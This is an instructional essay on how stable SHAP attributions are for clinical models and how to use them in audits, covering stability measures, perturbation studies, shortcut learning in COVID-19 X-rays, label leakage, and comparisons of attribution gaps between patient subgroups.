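An invented rule gives a sepsis risk of 0.5 if lactate is at least 2.0 millimoles per litre or heart rate is at least 90, and 0.2 otherwise. The comparison patient has a lactate of 1.0 and a heart rate of 70. A new patient has a lactate of 2.01 and a heart rate of 95. The laboratory repeats the lactate test and gets 1.99.

| Inputs known | Risk with lactate 2.01 | Risk with lactate 1.99 |
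|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lactate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Heart rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When lactate is 2.01, either lactate or heart rate is enough to raise the predicted risk by 0.3. Whichever input is added first gets all the credit, and SHAP averages over both orders, so each has an attribution of 0.15. When lactate is 1.99, it no longer raises the risk, so heart rate gets 0.30 and lactate gets 0. The predicted risk is 0.5 in both cases.

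This can happen because the attributions depend on every row of the table, while the prediction is just the value in the last row. Local accuracy doesn't prevent it, because it fixes only the sum of the two attributions, at 0.30.

Decision trees consist of thresholds like these. In a random forest of a hundred trees, if the input crosses a threshold in one tree, the forest's attributions change by a hundredth of that tree's jump. The forest's jumps are smaller than a single tree's, but there are many more of them, and they can add up if many trees split an important input at nearly the same value.

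### Four ways to measure the change

The simplest measure is the total absolute change. If $\phi_i(x)$ is the attribution of input $i$ for the original record $x$, and $x'$ is the changed record, then

$$D=\sum_i\bigl|\phi_i(x')-\phi_i(x)\bigr|$$

For the lactate patient, $D$ is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. It has the same units as the prediction, so a value on the log-odds scale isn't comparable with one on the probability scale. It also grows with the number of inputs, so 300 changes of 0.001 would also give 0.30. And it doesn't account for how much the record changed, though 0.30 would be unremarkable if lactate had fallen from 6 to 1.

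The local Lipschitz ratio takes the size of the input change into account. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed searching the neighbourhood of each record for the change that moves the explanation most, relative to its own size:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|_2}{\|x'-x\|_2}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the radius of the neighbourhood and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares. For the two lactate readings, the ratio is 0.212/0.02, about 10.6. Readings of 2.001 and 1.999 would give 106, and the ratio would grow without limit for still closer pairs. The result for a tree model therefore depends heavily on how close the search gets to a threshold.

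The ratio also depends on units. Recording lactate in milligrams per decilitre rather than millimoles per litre would make it about nine times smaller, so the auditor should standardise the inputs first. Sampling noise can also inflate the ratio. If attributions vary by 0.01 between identical runs, an input change of 0.001 produces a ratio of 10 from noise alone.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola gave a second version of the ratio for inputs such as yes/no answers, where small changes make no sense. It compares only real records that lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other. This avoids inventing patients, but in a data set of a few hundred people with twenty laboratory values, many patients would have no close neighbour. They also said that no value of the ratio is ideal for every purpose, and used it only to compare methods.

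The other two measures look at the order of the inputs. Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $d_i$ is the change in the rank of input $i$. It is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. This formula assumes no ties. In the lactate example the first reading leaves the two inputs tied, so there is no order to correlate with the second.

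The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two lists of top features. It is the number of features that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. If two top-three lists share two features, the index is 2/4, or 0.5.

The sepsis patient from the first section had attributions of 0.255 for lactate, 0.090 for age and 0.075 for heart rate. The next table shows three invented changes that leave the predicted risk at 0.52.

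| Change | Lactate | Age | Heart rate | Total absolute change | Rank correlation | Overlap of top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and heart rate swap places | 0.255 | 0.080 | 0.085 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Credit evens out | 0.150 | 0.140 | 0.130 | 0.21 | 1 | 1 |
| Heart rate changes sign | 0.350 | 0.100 | −0.030 | 0.21 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, both ranking measures drop sharply although no attribution moved by more than 0.01. In the other two rows they show no change, even though lactate's attribution fell by 0.105 in one and heart rate changed from raising the predicted risk to lowering it in the other. The total absolute change is the same in those two rows, so it can't be used to detect the change of sign. An auditor therefore needs one measure of how much the attributions change and one of how their ranking changes, and should count sign changes separately.

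Rank correlation can also mislead when a model has many inputs. Most of them may have attributions close to zero, which makes their order arbitrary, and changes in that order can dominate the result. Comparing only the top-ranked inputs avoids this, but it misses a rarely used input that suddenly becomes influential without reaching the top ranks.

### What smoothness guarantees

Attributions can't jump if the model's predictions change only gradually. A model is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$ if moving a record by a distance $\delta$ never changes the prediction by more than $L\delta$. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved that interventional Shapley values for such a model satisfy

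$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2\le 2\sqrt d\,L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs.

The bound follows from the table of predictions, where each entry is an average of the model's predictions and so can change by at most $L\delta$. A marginal contribution is the difference between two entries, so it can change by at most $2L\delta$. The same limit applies to the Shapley value. If all $d$ attributions change by that much, the Euclidean length of the change is $2L\delta\sqrt d$.

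Suppose a model has 25 standardised inputs and $L$ is 0.1, so moving a record by one standard deviation changes the predicted risk by at most 0.1. If a repeat test moves one input by 0.1 standard deviations, the prediction can change by at most 0.01, while the bound on the change in attributions is 2 × 5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.10. If the model were linear, only the retested input's attribution would change, by at most 0.01. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are often too conservative because they assume the worst case everywhere.

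Conditional Shapley values have a weaker guarantee, with $L$ replaced by $L+2BM$. $B$ is the largest absolute value the model can return, which is 1 for a probability. $M$ is an upper bound on how quickly the distribution of the absent inputs changes as the known ones change, and it is zero for independent inputs. For the previous section's example of two normally distributed tests with a correlation of 0.8, the paper's formula gives an $M$ of about 1.05. That raises the constant from 0.1 to about 2.2, and a correlation of 0.99 would raise it to about 10. The constant grows with correlation because, when one test nearly determines another, a small change in the first shifts the whole range of plausible values for the second.

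The guarantee does not cover the lactate rule, decision trees, random forests or gradient-boosted trees, because their predictions jump and no finite $L$ holds across a jump. Even for a neural network, the guarantee may be too loose to help. A network whose predicted risk rises smoothly from 0.2 to 0.5 between lactate readings of 1.99 and 2.01 has an $L$ of at least 15 per millimole per litre. With two inputs, the bound on the attribution change between those readings would be at least 0.85, which is more than the predicted risk at either reading.

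Replacing Shapley values with a simpler rule would not solve the problem. Leave-one-out credits each input with the drop in the prediction when only that input is absent. In the lactate example, it gives heart rate 0 at 2.01 and 0.30 at 1.99, a jump twice as large as the one in its Shapley value. Lin and colleagues conclude that the stability of attributions depends largely on the stability of the model. In neural networks trained on wine-quality data and handwritten digits, they found that stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, made the attributions change less. A supplier could try stronger weight decay when training a clinical network, provided the network still predicts well.

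### Noise in patient records

Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, measured stability on four public health data sets. They trained a random forest of 100 trees on each and explained it with TreeSHAP and with LIME. They then added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every input and calculated the total absolute change in the attributions for each test record, without retraining the forest. The table gives the mean change, with the standard deviation across records in brackets.

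| Data set | Records | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean section | 26,284 | 0.0002 (0.0004) | 0.0477 (0.0338) |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1,151 | 0.0132 (0.0219) | 0.0428 (0.0197) |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.0078 (0.0193) | 0.0422 (0.0202) |
| Early diabetes | 520 | 0.0002 (0.0009) | 0.0672 (0.0272) |

SHAP attributions changed less than LIME attributions on all four data sets, by a factor of about three for retinopathy and more than 300 for early diabetes. Part of the change in LIME's attributions could come from a new random draw, since LIME relies on randomly generated records near the patient and TreeSHAP uses no random sampling.

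For SHAP, the standard deviation of the total change is larger than the mean on every data set. Since the total change cannot be negative, this suggests that the attributions barely change for many patients and change much more for a few, so the average describes neither group well. A forest's thresholds would produce this pattern.

The two smallest SHAP values may be due more to how the data sets code their inputs than to SHAP. Many of the inputs for early diabetes are symptoms coded as 0 or 1. A tree would normally split such an input at 0.5, so adding 0.01 to a 0 leaves the patient on the same branch. The retinopathy and breast cancer data contain more continuous measurements, and their SHAP attributions changed more.

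Qureshi and colleagues warn that this noise does not represent how patients realistically change. It can change a yes/no value from 0 to 0.01, push a measurement outside its possible range, and move related measurements in opposite directions. It also treats all units alike, so the same 0.01 is a tenth of the width of the normal range for blood pH but clinically meaningless for a platelet count of 250. The results are useful for comparing explanation methods under the same computational test, but a hospital cannot use them to determine how much its own attributions will change when a laboratory repeats a sample.

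The study also shows why stability alone is a poor reason to choose an explanation. Qureshi and colleagues tested TabNet, a neural network for tabular data that selects which inputs to use for each patient. On the breast cancer data, its built-in explanations changed the least of any method (0.0000 to four decimal places), but TabNet classified only 43% of the test records correctly. An explanation that never changed would get a perfect stability score even if it had nothing to do with the model.

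The type of change also matters. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) describes an experiment in which Pawlicki altered SHAP's inputs by shuffling values, inserting the median or adding normally distributed noise. Shuffling had the largest effect, and the results varied between data sets. Shuffling gives a patient somebody else's measurement, so a large change in the attributions may be correct.

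### Corrupted medical images

Changes in contrast, compression or sensor noise are the image equivalent of measurement error. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested ten explanation methods on skin photographs, chest X-rays and retinal scans. SHAP was not among them. The two most closely related methods were Integrated Gradients, which GradientSHAP extends to many comparison images, and DeepLIFT, on which DeepSHAP builds. The other eight use gradients, activations or attention in the network without averaging over a background sample.

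Reducing the contrast of the skin photographs barely affected accuracy. Four convolutional networks scored 0.91 to 0.93 on the originals and 0.90 to 0.93 on the altered images. Repetto and colleagues compared the explanation maps before and after the change using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for very different ones. Integrated Gradients maps scored 0.52 to 0.71. DeepLIFT maps scored 0.72 to 0.77 on three of the networks.

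JPEG compression and speckle noise (a grainy pattern), however, reduced the four networks' accuracy on the skin photographs to between 0.72 and 0.83. A changed map in those tests may correctly show that the network was relying on something else, so the contrast test is better evidence about the explanations themselves.

Repetto and colleagues also altered images to distort the explanation without changing the predicted class. Each pixel changed by less than 1% of the brightness range, too little to see.

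| Method | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.32–0.47 | 0.68–0.76 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.39–0.54 | 0.66–0.86 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.64–0.93 | 0.76–0.90 |

The figures are average structural similarity for each of the four convolutional networks. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of the image, was the most stable overall. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad has a Lipschitz bound that falls as the added noise increases and does not depend on the number of pixels, which may help to explain this stability. GradientSHAP also averages gradients over many images, so it might be more stable than Integrated Gradients, but the study of the four networks didn't test it.

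Part of the apparent instability comes from comparing maps pixel by pixel. Repetto and colleagues devised a second score, which compares where the importance lies after each map is slightly blurred. For DeepLIFT on chest X-rays with one network, this score was 0.65, while structural similarity was 0.39. A radiologist may not care which of two neighbouring pixels has the higher attribution, as long as both are in the same part of the lung. It would make sense for an audit of SHAP on images to add up the attributions within each lung, the heart and the image border, and measure how stable those totals are.

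Two features of the study limit what it can show about SHAP. It kept only positive attributions, so it could not detect a region that changed from raising the prediction to lowering it. The deliberate tests also required the predicted class to stay the same but allowed its probability to change. If the probability changed, local accuracy would require the SHAP attributions to change too.

### Deliberate changes to security records

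Outside medicine, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, examined how deliberate changes to tabular data affect SHAP attributions. They trained classifiers on four data sets to recognise phishing websites and malicious network traffic, then altered the records to make the classifiers err. For the tree models, they computed attributions with interventional TreeSHAP, so shifts in the attributions could not come from sampling error.

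On three of the data sets, one type of alteration had little effect on the accuracy of XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees.

| Data set | Accuracy on original records | Average accuracy on altered records |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 0.981 | 0.980 |
| Network traffic from connected devices | 0.998 | 0.973 |
| Encrypted traffic | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| General network traffic | 0.974 | 0.886 |

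Rajhans and Khawarev found that the attributions shifted even though the alteration was too weak to fool the classifier. They conclude that such an alteration can still mislead an analyst who reads the explanation.

It is harder to tell how far the attributions shifted, because the study's main index measures the shape of the change and not its size. The index divides the average shift across all strengths of alteration by the shift at the greatest strength, and subtracts the result from 1. A model whose attributions shift by 0.001 at the weakest alteration and no further would score close to 0, the worst value, while one whose attributions shift steadily, reaching 10 at the greatest strength, would score 0.5. Rajhans and Khawarev found that, under a stronger alteration of the encrypted traffic, XGBoost scored as more stable than the random forest, although its average shift was about ten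 times as large. That factor of ten is itself doubtful, because XGBoost's attributions were in log-odds and the forest's were in probabilities.

Accuracy also doesn't detect changes in a model's score that leave the predicted label the same. If a phishing score falls from 0.99 to 0.70, the classifier still gives the right label, but the attributions must account for the lower score. Some of the reported shift in attributions may therefore correctly reflect the change in score.

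Each input could change independently by up to 0.3 standard deviations, which can produce impossible network records, such as byte counts that don't fit the number of packets. The clinical equivalent would be a diastolic blood pressure above the systolic one. The study shows that a tree model's attributions can change even when its label stays the same, but its figures can't be applied to patient data.

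### Unstable explanation or changed reasoning

In the lactate example, all the measures that can be calculated show a large change, but the SHAP attributions are correct. The patient met both criteria for high risk at a lactate of 2.01 and only one at 1.99, so the basis for the model's prediction changed and the attributions changed with it.

To separate such cases from a faulty explanation, the auditor can first check how much the prediction changed. Under local accuracy, the total absolute change in the attributions cannot be smaller than the change in the prediction if the background sample stays the same. If the sepsis patient's risk falls from 0.52 to 0.47, at least 0.05 of the change in the attributions is unavoidable. Any change beyond that is credit moving between inputs, as is the whole 0.30 for the lactate patient.

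The auditor next recomputes the attributions for the unchanged record. If they change about as much as they did for the changed record, the cause is sampling, and the model's reasoning may not have changed. If the method is exact, the attributions can change only if at least one entry in the table of predictions has changed, and the auditor can find out which.

For the lactate patient, the entry with lactate known and heart rate absent fell from 0.5 to 0.2. That entry is the predicted risk for someone with the patient's lactate and the comparison patient's heart rate of 70. Real patients have such combinations, and the model would give them different risks depending on which side of 2.0 their lactate falls. But interventional SHAP also runs the model on combinations that no real patient has. If only the entries from those combinations have moved, the shift has little bearing on the risks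 the model gives real patients. To check, the auditor can search the hospital's records for patients close to the combinations whose entries moved most.

Some stability measures are designed to account for this distinction. Conti and colleagues report that Agarwal and colleagues criticised the original Lipschitz ratio for assuming that a model behaves similarly on similar inputs. Agarwal's group proposed dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output, or by the change in its internal representation of the record. For the lactate patient, the output didn't change, so dividing by the change in output gives no finite value. Dividing by the change in internal representation could work, because the two readings take different branches of the tree.

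Whether a jump in the attributions is desirable depends on their purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that someone debugging a model needs an exact account of what influenced the output, including noise and artefacts. Someone trying to understand the disease needs an explanation that focuses on the features the model uses consistently, and it may have to be steadier than the model. An auditor needs the exact account. Averaging the attributions over nearby records might give the lactate patient 0.075 for lactate and 0.225 for heart rate, which doesn't describe the model's behaviour at either reading. It is more informative to report the ranges, 0 to 0.15 for lactate and 0.15 to 0.30 for heart rate.

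An explanation can be correct and still reveal a weakness in the model. If ordinary measurement error often moves patients across the threshold, the hospital may want a model that responds to lactate more gradually.

### A test based on measurement error

Qureshi and colleagues call for future tests to use changes that keep categories intact, stay within each measurement's possible range and reflect how it actually varies. Hospitals already have much of the information an auditor would need to do this. The laboratory knows how precise its tests are, the data dictionary should give the rounding rules, and the patient records contain repeat measurements.

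1. **Set the limits in advance.** The auditor decides which changes would matter to the people using the attributions. For example, the leading input should stay the same in at least 95% of the altered copies of a record, and no attribution larger than 0.05 should change sign. There is no universal pass mark, so the audit record should give the reason for each limit.

2. **Measure the variation without any change.** The repeat runs already planned for the audit supply this figure. The later tests can only detect changes larger than it.

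3. **Simulate assay error.** The laboratory supplies the standard deviation of repeated tests on the same sample, at several concentrations, because precision often differs between low and high values. Suppose it is 0.08 for a lactate near 2.0. Both the original and the repeat reading contain error, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.08 × √2, or about 0.11. If a patient's first reading is 2.05, about one in three repeat readings will fall below 2.0. The auditor adds differences of this size to the recorded value, keeps the results within the possible range and rounds them as the laboratory would.

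4. **Test the rounding itself.** An analyser may send 1.96 to one system while another stores 2.0. The lactate rule would treat these as different sides of the threshold. The auditor runs the same records at full precision and at each level of rounding that the hospital's systems use.

5. **Use real repeat measurements.** The auditor looks for pairs such as two lactate results from the same blood sample, or two heart rates taken a minute apart, and substitutes the second for the first. Real pairs include errors that a simulation might miss, such as a sample left standing too long. Longer gaps are less useful because the patient may have changed. Staff also tend to repeat surprising results, so the available pairs may not represent all patients.

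6. **Keep the record consistent.** If the model uses weight, height and body mass index, the auditor recalculates the index after changing the weight. Sex and past diagnoses stay as they are unless the hospital has evidence of how often staff record them incorrectly, in which case the auditor changes the whole category.

7. **Report the distribution.** For each patient, the auditor records the change in the prediction, the total absolute change, the overlap of the top three inputs and any changes of sign. The report gives the median and the worst 5% of patients as well as the mean, and shows patients near the alarm threshold separately. Applied to a patient with a lactate of 2.05 and a heart rate of 95, step 3 would give lactate an attribution of 0.15 in about two thirds of the copies and 0 in the rest, if only lactate varies. Heart rate would never rank below lactate, so that conclusion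 is safe even though its exact share is not.

8. **Include a change that should matter.** The auditor also raises lactate from 1.0 to 4.0 in records where the model's prediction responds to it. If the attributions stay the same, the method is insensitive and its good results in the other tests count for nothing.

9. **Find the cause of each large shift.** The auditor checks whether the prediction moved, whether a repeat run gives the same shift, and which entries in the table of predictions changed. Sampling noise calls for more samples, and impossible combinations call for another look at the background sample. If the model really does change its reasoning within the range of measurement error, the auditor should report that to the supplier as a property of the model.

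## Checking what a clinical model relies on

Even if a model's attributions barely change between runs or blood tests, the model may still rely on something it shouldn't, such as a hospital's stamp on an X-ray. Attributions help an auditor find such faults, but the auditor needs a test that doesn't use SHAP to establish whether a fault is real and how much it matters.

### The audit in order

Suppose a hospital is considering a model that predicts, 24 hours after admission, whether a patient will die before discharge. The auditor works through five steps.

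1. State the suspected fault. "The model relies on diagnosis codes that staff enter after the first 24 hours" is specific enough to test, while "the model may be biased" is not. The auditor writes down which inputs are under suspicion, what their attributions would look like if the suspicion were right, and what result would count against it.
2. Choose the patients. A random sample shows how often the fault affects predictions, but it may contain few patients for whom the suspected input and the illness come apart. The auditor adds some of these, such as patients with a code for palliative care who went home alive.
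3. Compute the attributions with the settings fixed in advance, and look at individual patients as well as averages. If a palliative care code adds 0.40 to the predicted risk and 1% of patients have it, its mean absolute attribution is only about 0.008. It would rank below a heart rate that moves every prediction by 0.02.
4. Compare the attributions with clinical expectation. Clinicians who haven't seen the results write down how each input should affect the risk, and the hospital's data staff add when its value enters the record. Clinicians who see the ranking first can find a reason for almost anything in it.
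5. Confirm the finding without SHAP, by changing the suspected input, refitting the model without it, or running the model on patients from elsewhere.

A ranking by mean absolute attribution leaves out direction, so it isn't enough for step 4. In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove that an input can rank first and still have no overall upward or downward trend. Their example is a model that responds to the square of an input, so high and low values have the same effect. Potassium is a clinical example, since very low and very high levels are both dangerous. The clinicians should therefore sketch the curve they expect, and the auditor should plot each input's attributions against its values.

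### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the networks were recognising where an image came from. Many groups had taken all their COVID-19 images from one source and all their other images from another, so any difference between the sources also distinguished the COVID-19 images from the rest.

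To test this, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way. Their first data set combined 408 COVID-19 images, collected from publication figures and websites, with 112,120 images from a single American hospital. In the second, both kinds of image came from the Valencia region of Spain. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

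The networks scored above 0.99 on new images from the sources used in training, but only between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other data set, losing about half or more of their advantage over guessing. Simpler models did no better. The drop remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a difference in how the two collections defined the disease did not explain it.

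Attribution maps were made with GradientSHAP to see what the networks were using, with COVID-negative training images as the background. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the image edges, the diaphragm and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images. They report the networks' output in log-odds.

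| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 |
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 |
| Shoulders move to the top corners of a negative image | −11.24 | −4.77 |

The first edit raised the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. The second edit lowered the probability only from above 99.99% to about 98.8%, so the network still classified the image as positive.

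Any edit to an image might change a network's output, so DeGrave and colleagues compared the marker swap with 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's score by more than the marker swap did. The edits show that the network responds to markers in particular images, and the drop in AUROC on the other data set shows that the problem extends beyond those images.

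### Information recorded after the outcome

In hospital records, the most common equivalent of the X-ray marker is leakage, where an input contains information that wouldn't exist yet when the model makes its prediction. Diagnosis codes are a frequent source. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* explains that coders typically assign them for billing after the patient has left, and that the codes don't show when the diagnosis was made.

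In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that 40.2% of published models for predicting events during a hospital stay used diagnostic codes. In a study of 180,640 patients, their own models trained on these codes predicted death in hospital with high accuracy. The most important codes included those for brain death and palliative care, which come too late to help predict a death. An auditor would recognise this fault from the ranking of the codes.

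A leaking input can also look reasonable. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) studied models that use answers to an American health survey to identify people who have had a heart attack. They trained ten kinds of model on data from 442,067 respondents and removed suspect inputs in stages.

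| Inputs | Number | AUROC across the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39 | 0.891–0.893 |
| Without diagnosed angina or coronary disease, and without chest CT | 37 | 0.840–0.844 |
| Also without previous stroke | 36 | 0.831–0.836 |
| Only what people can report without a clinician | 15 | 0.818–0.823 |

Removing two inputs lowered every model's performance by about 0.05. A cardiologist would expect angina near the top of the ranking, so checking the ranking against clinical expectation would not have flagged it. The survey covers a single point in time and doesn't show which diagnosis came first, so angina may have been a real warning sign for some respondents. But a screening model is meant for people with undiagnosed heart disease, and they would not have an angina diagnosis.

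Bin Tareaf and colleagues sorted the inputs into these groups before fitting any model, by considering what each one meant. Leaks of this kind can be found without attributions, as can the leak in the autism screening models examined in *Label leakage unmasked*. In the public data sets used to train those models, the label comes from a questionnaire score, and the inputs include the score or the answers behind it, so a model only has to reconstruct the scoring rule.

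SHAP is more useful for free text, where nobody can review every word in advance. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained to predict from clinical notes whether a spine surgery patient would go home the next day, as happened in 438 of 1,956 admissions. Although the researchers had filtered the notes by date, the words with the highest attributions included "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc", because the surgical team had already planned the discharge and written it down.

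Cho and colleagues masked words that had a high attribution and also appeared on a prepared list of discharge terms. They retrained the model on the masked notes, then tested the original and retrained models on unmasked notes.

| Measure | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Precision (share of predicted next-day discharges that were correct) | 0.61 | 0.66 |
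| Recall (share of actual next-day discharges found) | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Brier score (mean squared error of the probabilities) | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The retrained model found fewer next-day discharges, but its predicted probabilities were closer to what happened. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they did not mask random words for comparison, so the improvement may not depend on which words SHAP picked out. The procedure also relied on a prepared list, so it could not remove a giveaway phrase that nobody had thought of. In their example, "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" loses only the word "tomorrow", and the remaining words reveal almost as much.

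The data preparation may also have strengthened the leak. The researchers kept notes from the day before discharge for patients who went home the day after surgery, but removed notes from that day onwards for patients who stayed longer. If the longer-stay records included notes from after the day of surgery, as this rule allows, phrases like "home tomorrow" would have survived mainly in the records of patients who left early. SHAP can show that the model relies on the phrase, but an auditor would have to read the code that assembled the data to find out why the phrase predicts so well.

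### Tests that doctors order when they are worried

Doctors tend to order a lactate test when a patient looks ill, so the order itself predicts death, whatever the result. A hypothetical model that uses only lactate shows how this appears in SHAP attributions.

| Lactate | Share of patients | Predicted risk | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not measured | 70% | 0.02 | −0.035 |
| Normal | 20% | 0.08 | +0.025 |
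| High | 10% | 0.25 | +0.195 |

The average risk is 0.055, so a normal result raises the prediction above average. This happens because the model has learned that doctors order the test when they are concerned about a patient. To find this pattern, the auditor should plot patients without a measurement separately. If the software fills in missing results with a normal value and doesn't record which ones were missing, the plot won't show the pattern.

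A doctor's concern is real information, so the model may predict well as long as ordering habits stay the same. But if the hospital starts testing everyone on admission, a well patient with a normal lactate moves from the first row to the second, and the predicted risk rises from 0.02 to 0.08 even though the patient's condition hasn't changed.

The auditor can measure the dependence without SHAP by fitting a second model to the times and types of tests ordered, without their results. If this second model predicts nearly as well as the full model, the results add little. Chest CT in the heart attack survey is probably an input of this kind, since people often have a scan because a doctor suspects disease. Bin Tareaf and colleagues note that the time since a person's last check-up, which they kept, may carry a similar signal.

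### Comparing two groups of patients

A model that doesn't receive ethnicity or income may still use inputs that stand in for them. An auditor can start by identifying which inputs account for the difference in average predictions between two groups. Padmanabhan and colleagues advise against using SHAP to compare individual patients across subgroups. Group averages are easier to compare, as long as the SHAP values for both groups are computed against the same background sample.

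By local accuracy, each patient's prediction is

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i(x)$$

where $\phi_0$ is the average prediction over the background sample. Averaging both sides over the patients in group A gives

$$\bar f_A=\phi_0+\sum_i\bar\phi_{i,A}$$

and the same holds for group B. Since $\phi_0$ is the same in both, it cancels when the auditor subtracts one from the other:

$$\bar f_A-\bar f_B=\sum_i\bigl(\bar\phi_{i,A}-\bar\phi_{i,B}\bigr)$$

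In this invented example, the average predicted risk is 0.21 in group A, 0.15 in group B and 0.17 in the background sample.

| Input | Mean attribution, A | Mean attribution, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior visits | +0.025 | −0.010 | 0.035 |
| Creatinine (a marker of kidney function) | +0.012 | −0.008 | 0.020 |
| All other inputs | +0.003 | −0.002 | 0.005 |
| Total | +0.040 | −0.020 | 0.060 |

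Prior visits account for more than half of the 0.06 gap. If the model adds 0.01 for each visit, then patients in group A average 3.5 more visits. In such a linear model, the background sample doesn't affect how interventional SHAP splits the gap. When inputs interact, a different background can change the split, though not the total.

If each group were used as its own background, the attributions would no longer show the gap. Each group's baseline would equal its average prediction, so its attributions would sum to zero on average, and the whole 0.06 would be the difference between the two baselines.

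The row for all other inputs may combine large gaps that partly cancel out. Its 0.005 could be the sum of 0.030 from one input and −0.025 from another, so the auditor should list the largest gaps in both directions. Small gaps may also be due to chance. With 500 patients in each group and attributions that vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of a gap is about 0.003, so chance could explain a gap of 0.005 but is very unlikely to explain one of 0.035.

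The decomposition describes the predictions and makes no use of what happened to the patients. The same table could come from any of these situations:

| Actual rate, A | Actual rate, B | The model's average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.15 | None in either group |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | Overestimates risk in A by 0.06 |
| 0.27 | 0.15 | Underestimates risk in A by 0.06 |

The second row could arise if patients in group A live closer to the hospital and visit more often for the same degree of illness. In the third row, the model predicts a higher risk for group A but still underestimates it. An auditor needs outcomes to distinguish these cases, and the model's probabilities must first be on the right scale. Most of the models in the heart attack study gave extra weight to the rare positive cases during training, and their predicted risks differed from the observed rates by 0.23 to 0.29 on average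 before Bin Tareaf and colleagues recalibrated the models.

A model can also be right on average in both groups yet still miss more cases in one. Bin Tareaf and colleagues set a single alarm threshold meant to catch at least 85% of people who had had a heart attack. Their interpretable model caught 89.0% of the men and 75.4% of the women. The gap averaged 12.8 percentage points over five repetitions and was nearly the same for XGBoost.

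Deleting every term that involved sex from the interpretable model reduced the gap to 4.3 points, so other inputs still produced about a third of it. Using a separate threshold for each sex reduced it to 1.3 points, but the share of alarms that were correct then differed between the sexes by 7.0 points rather than 3.8. Attributions can't settle which of these two kinds of equality to choose, because that is a decision about care. *A Survey of the Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Informatics* (Eshkiki, Tanhaei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers and similarly concluded that explanations can help identify possible bias but that fairness also requires other methods.

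Outcome data also have gaps. The survey records a person with an undiagnosed heart attack as never having had one. If doctors miss more heart attacks in women than in men, the true difference in detection is larger than the data show.

### Tests that do not rely on attributions

The quickest test is to change the suspected input in real records and rerun the model, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers. The auditor should also change unsuspected inputs by the same amount as a control. If several inputs carry the same information, such as "discharge" and "dc" in one note, the auditor should change them together, because any one left unchanged may be enough to keep the prediction the same. Like interventional SHAP, this test can mislead when the altered record is unlike any real patient's. A large change in the output shows that the model uses the input, but not that it is wrong to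 use it.

Removing the input and refitting shows how much the model's accuracy depends on it. A drop in accuracy doesn't prove leakage, since removing a valid input such as lactate from a sepsis model would probably lower accuracy too. The palliative care code was a leak because of its timing. If accuracy stays the same, either the model made little use of the input or another input has replaced it. The auditor should therefore compute attributions for the refitted model and see which inputs now have larger ones.

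Testing the model at another hospital can expose shortcuts that exist only where the training data came from, but it misses shortcuts that both hospitals share. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, almost as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If COVID-19 is more common in the same sex at both hospitals, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the test.

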